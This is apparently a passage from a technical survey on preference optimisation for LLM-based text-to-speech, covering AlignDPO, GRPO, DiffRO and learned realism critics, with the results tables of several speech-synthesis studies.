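$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}} = -\frac{1}{L} \log \sum_{\text{paths}} \prod_{t} A_{t,\,\text{path}(t)}$$

The sum covers every path that passes through all the text units in order. Suppose three speech tokens cover two text units, and their attention to the first unit is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The possible paths are 1-1-2 and 1-2-2, and each has a product of 0.405, so the score is 0.105. If attention were always split equally, the score would be 0.693; lower scores mean clearer tracking. The actual method also allows a token to match no unit.

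AlignDPO adds this score to the DPO loss, for the preferred sample only:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(y_w)$$

Applying the term to a dispreferred clip would train the model to align the text with speech that skips or repeats part of it. The group built 156,000 pairs by ranking the model's clips on word errors, speaker similarity and a separate measure of alignment. They kept a pair only if two recognisers agreed about it and the preferred clip also matched the speaker's voice better.

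On 706 English sentences, an automatic detector counted clips with skipped, repeated or invented words. Severe cases had at least four such errors.

| Training | Clips with errors | Severe cases | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 29.8% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| DPO | 15.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| AlignDPO | 11.3% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

Human listeners found a real error in only about half of the flagged clips they checked, so the true error rates are probably lower than the detector's. Their check confirmed the order of the models, with errors in 24 of about 53 clips from the original model, 10 from the DPO model and 5 from AlignDPO.

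Zhou and colleagues also added the CTC term to supervised training, with ten times the weight and no preference pairs. This made the model's attention far more concentrated, but 28.6% of its clips still had errors, almost as many as before. When this model generated speech freely, its attention was often on the wrong part of the text, and its CTC score was 2.12, compared with 1.13 for AlignDPO.

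## Online reinforcement learning returns to speech, 2025 to 2026

From 2025, more speech groups used online reinforcement learning, mostly group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains on each generated clip's score instead of on preference pairs. In a Korean call-centre study, GRPO reduced recognition errors but made the voice monotonous, while DPO on human labels avoided this. Later experiments suggest that the cause was a reward that ignored intonation, not GRPO itself. Recent speech systems use GRPO, DPO, backpropagation through the reward model, or a combination of these.

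### How GRPO works

GRPO is a version of PPO without a value model, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024. For speech, each training step has four parts:

1. The current policy generates a group of $G$ clips from the same text and voice sample.
2. A decoder turns the tokens into sound, and automatic measures give each clip a reward $r_i$.
3. Each reward is compared with the rest of the group to give an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$.
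4. The policy raises the probability of the tokens in clips with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

The objective, as given in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

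Suppose four clips have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. DPO would typically pair the first clip with the last and ignore the other two. GRPO learns from all four, but it gives every token in a clip the same advantage, so one wrong word lowers the advantage of every token in that clip.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training treat trivial differences as important, because the advantages would be the same if the differences between the four rewards were ten times smaller. For this reason, *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) and Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) subtract the mean but skip the division. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) keeps the division but discards groups with a standard deviation below 0.02. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini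 Technical Report*, used a lower threshold of 0.005 and still kept only 2,348 groups from 5,089 training texts.

### What fresh samples cost

NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, a guide for users of its speech model, describes both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, the developer generates six clips per text once, pairs the best with the worst, and can reuse the pairs for several epochs. GRPO generates 12 clips per text during training by default, so a batch of two texts requires 24 new clips before each update. Speech recognisers and other scoring networks must then process every clip.

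In return, the training data is updated as the policy changes, as in online DPO for text. NVIDIA generally recommends GRPO for this reason, and because it needs less setup and storage and can combine several rewards. It recommends DPO when human judgements are available or the developer wants close control over the pairs. The guide contains no measurements to support these recommendations. GRPO's ability to combine rewards is also only a small advantage, since DPO pairs can combine several measures too.

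*Resonate* (2026) compares GRPO with offline DPO on a model that generates sounds from text descriptions. GRPO did better on every measure, including AQA, where it scored 0.737 against 0.676. Running SFT before GRPO gave worse results than applying GRPO straight to the pretrained model.

### The Korean call-centre study

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO and DPO on conversational Korean in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model Llasa on 36,000 hours of Korean, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls.

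GRPO training used 1.6 million texts and a reward that combined CER with a likelihood score from the speech recogniser Whisper. A second version added speaker similarity. For DPO, people labelled 200 new pairs in each of three rounds, and the latest model became both the starting point and the reference policy for the next round.

The test set, KoCC-TTS, has 50 phrases from real calls. In blind comparisons, 27 listeners cast 596 votes, which the group converted into Elo ratings.

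| Model | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO, recogniser reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

GRPO with only the recogniser reward had the lowest character error rate (CER) but also the lowest listener rating. Its pitch varied less than the original model's, and the ratings imply that listeners would choose the original about 91% of the time. Adding speaker similarity to the reward made many clips continue after the text had ended, which raised the CER, but listeners still rated this version higher than the one trained with only the recogniser reward.

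The evidence that DPO improved naturalness is much weaker. Only the second round scored above the original model, and its 40-point lead implies a win rate of 56%. The test compared nine systems, and each pair received only about 17 votes on average, so the lead could be due to chance. All three DPO models also made more errors than the original. Because DPO started from the original model, the study doesn't show that DPO can repair a voice that GRPO has made flat.

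The training signals also differed, with DPO using human judgements of the speech and GRPO using recogniser scores. Shin and colleagues blame the reward rather than the optimiser. DPO might also have flattened the voice if its pairs had been ranked by CER, since ranking by a single metric has caused reward hacking elsewhere.

### Rewarding more than the words

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* tested the role of the reward more directly. Its second training stage used GSPO, a sequence-level variant of GRPO. The reward combined WER, speaker similarity and UTMOS with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating of how well the delivery suited the text. Before this stage, the model scored 89.8 for emotion on a voice from its training data. It scored 92.3 after training with the full reward and 62.9, with almost the same WER, after training without Gemini's rating.

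This supports Shin and colleagues' explanation, since only the reward changed, not the optimiser. A language model also judged the emotion benchmark, so the size of the drop may not match what listeners would hear.

Other groups have changed the reward in different ways. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) includes terms for variety between clips and for plausible pauses, and *EmphTTS* (2026) adds one for emphasis. For role-play speech, *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the CER exceeds a threshold, so an expressive clip with garbled words gets no reward.

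The speaker similarity reward that destabilised the Korean model worked for Inworld, which weighted it equally with WER and DNSMOS and generated eight clips per text. On English texts of varying length, average WER fell from 7.9% to 6.3% for TTS-1 and from 6.9% to 5.1% for the larger TTS-1-Max. WER does not measure whether the voice became flatter. Listeners preferred TTS-1-Max to an ElevenLabs model in 26 of 44 comparisons, but this test did not include a version trained without GRPO.

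### Learning a reward for realism

In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO in two stages to Audio8-TTS, a model with 600 million parameters. The first stage rewarded low WER and high speaker similarity. The second added a critic, a network trained to judge how realistic a clip sounds compared with a human recording of the same sentence.

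To train the critic, they ranked six speech systems in a blind listening test in which every system read the same sentences in the same voice. They used outputs from four of these systems as training data, along with the matching human recordings, which they ranked highest. A critic could learn to recognise each system by its technical quirks, much as DPO can learn to tell recordings from model output, so they also made copies of the clips with shortened or removed pauses. The critic had to score each clip lower as its pauses shrank, and to give all the systems similar scores once the pauses were gone.

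| Test | After SFT | After WER and similarity rewards | After adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine main languages, error rate | 5.41% | 5.01% | 4.86% |
| Nine main languages, speaker similarity | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Thirteen other languages, error rate | 22.36% | 22.53% | 20.77% |
| Thirteen other languages, speaker similarity | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

In a blind test, listeners rated the models from the first two columns similarly and the model from the last column substantially higher. So in this model the ordinary rewards did not make the voice sound better, and any flattening they caused was too slight to lower its rating. The critic scored longer pauses higher, which could also have encouraged slow speech, so the group penalised clips more than 35% longer than the recording.

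The recordings here are a standard of comparison rather than preferred samples, which avoids the collapse seen in several DPO experiments. But every training sentence needs a matching recording, and the pause copies don't train the critic specifically on pitch or loudness.

### Sending gradients through the reward

In PPO and GRPO, token sampling keeps the reward's gradients from reaching the policy. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025; a different group from Emo-DPO's) introduces DiffRO, which avoids this problem for speech. DiffRO uses a speech recogniser that reads speech tokens directly, so it skips the computationally intensive conversion to sound. The reward is the log-probability that the recogniser assigns to the intended text.

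DiffRO uses the Gumbel-Softmax technique to make sampling differentiable. It adds random noise to each token's log-probability and takes the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. When computing gradients, it replaces this hard choice with a softmax, a smooth function that gives every token some weight. The gradients then show which changes to individual tokens would make the text easier to recognise, whereas GRPO has only one score per clip.

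The group compared DiffRO with DPO on a CosyVoice 2 model fine-tuned on five speakers. For DPO, they built preference pairs by ranking five clips per text on WER and speaker similarity. The table gives the error rates.

| Test language | Before | DPO | DiffRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.50% | 1.27% | 1.09% |
| Chinese, difficult texts | 7.90% | 6.74% | 5.83% |
| English | 4.26% | 3.28% | 2.57% |
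| Japanese | 20.2% | 10.4% | 8.38% |
| Korean | 11.1% | 9.12% | 6.35% |

DiffRO did better in every row, but it also optimised recognition more directly than DPO, whose ranking included speaker similarity.

A reward computed on tokens can also differ from what listeners hear. In one test, the group trained the model towards a predicted quality of 2 out of 5. The score predicted from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but DNSMOS on the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The decoder had learned from clean speech and removed most of the noise. DiffRO needs a reward network that accepts the model's tokens and passes gradients back, so it can't use human judgements directly as the reward.

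### What recent systems use

Technical reports show no single standard method. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses DiffRO with a KL penalty, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* combines DiffRO with GRPO. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* describes a GRPO variant whose rewards come from the same networks that filtered and transcribed the training data. This keeps the standards consistent between data preparation and reinforcement learning, but any mistakes those networks make could affect both.

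*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on human-labelled pairs, followed by GSPO with rule-based rewards and fine-tuning for specific speakers. Its description of these stages omits the number of pairs and how much each stage contributed. Clark and colleagues also used DPO before GRPO to train ZONOS3-Mini. When the voice came from a speaker embedding, training reduced average WER across 55 test sets from 8.00% to 6.71%, but they compared the model only before and after both stages.

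*Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, isolates the DPO stage. The model generates one token per frame for the content and uses flow matching for the acoustic detail, so Mistral combined an ordinary DPO loss with a flow-based one. The preference pairs came from the model's own clips, ranked by measures including WER, speaker similarity and predicted quality.

| Test | WER before DPO | WER after DPO |
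|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% |
| Average of nine languages | 2.57% | 1.91% |

German accounts for more than half of the average improvement. Hindi had the largest rise in predicted quality of any language even though its word errors increased. Speaker similarity hardly changed. Mistral also kept training with the pretraining loss on high-quality speech during this stage, so DPO may not have caused all of the improvement. The developers stopped after one epoch because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic.

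*VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports that GRPO lowered English WER from 1.51% to 1.15% and Chinese CER from 1.29% to 1.17%, and raised speaker similarity in both languages. When training also updated the flow-matching part of the model, all four scores were worse than before GRPO.

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* gives the most detailed breakdown. It started from Qwen3-TTS and used samples from Gemini's speech model as the preferred ones. Voice conversion extended the data from 30 speakers to 500. Listeners rated naturalness and prosody from 1 to 5.

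| Training | Emotion score | English WER | Speaker similarity | Naturalness | Prosody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5 | 1.23% | 0.72 | 4.15 | 3.45 |
| SFT, 30 speakers | 59.5 | 1.66% | 0.60 | 4.05 | 3.70 |
| DPO, 30 speakers | 30.6 | 2.17% | 0.66 | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| DPO, 500 speakers | 66.8 | 1.65% | 0.55 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| GSPO after DPO with 500 speakers | 69.6 | 1.51% | 0.62 | 4.15 | 3.90 |

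DPO with 500 speakers produced most of the gain in emotion but reduced naturalness and speaker similarity. GSPO then restored naturalness and part of the similarity. With 30 speakers, SFT raised the emotion score far more than DPO did. In most earlier speech studies, SFT had helped little. But on one familiar voice, SFT lowered the score for difficult pronunciations from 65.3 to 53.3, while DPO raised it to 69.1.

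### Choosing between pairs and scores

Preference pairs are useful for qualities that people can hear but no available metric measures. A few people can label 200 pairs in a round, whereas GRPO needs a score for every clip generated during training, which is impractical to collect by hand.

Preference pairs also suit clear failures that occur in only some of a model's outputs. *GEPARD* (2026) uses DPO to reduce runaway speech, which continues after the text ends. For ZONOS3-Mini, Clark and colleagues paired each failed clip with the most similar complete clip of the same text, so that the two differed mainly in the failure.

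Scores are the better choice when a reliable measure exists and improvement is gradual. They are also useful when two clips from the same model sound too similar for a listener to prefer one. If the measure covers only part of what matters, a developer can train a critic on human comparisons, as Cai and colleagues did, and use it in GRPO.

GRPO can't teach a model a kind of delivery that it never produces, and neither can DPO on the model's own clips. So if the original model lacks the desired delivery, it makes sense to run DPO on a stronger model's speech first and GRPO afterwards.
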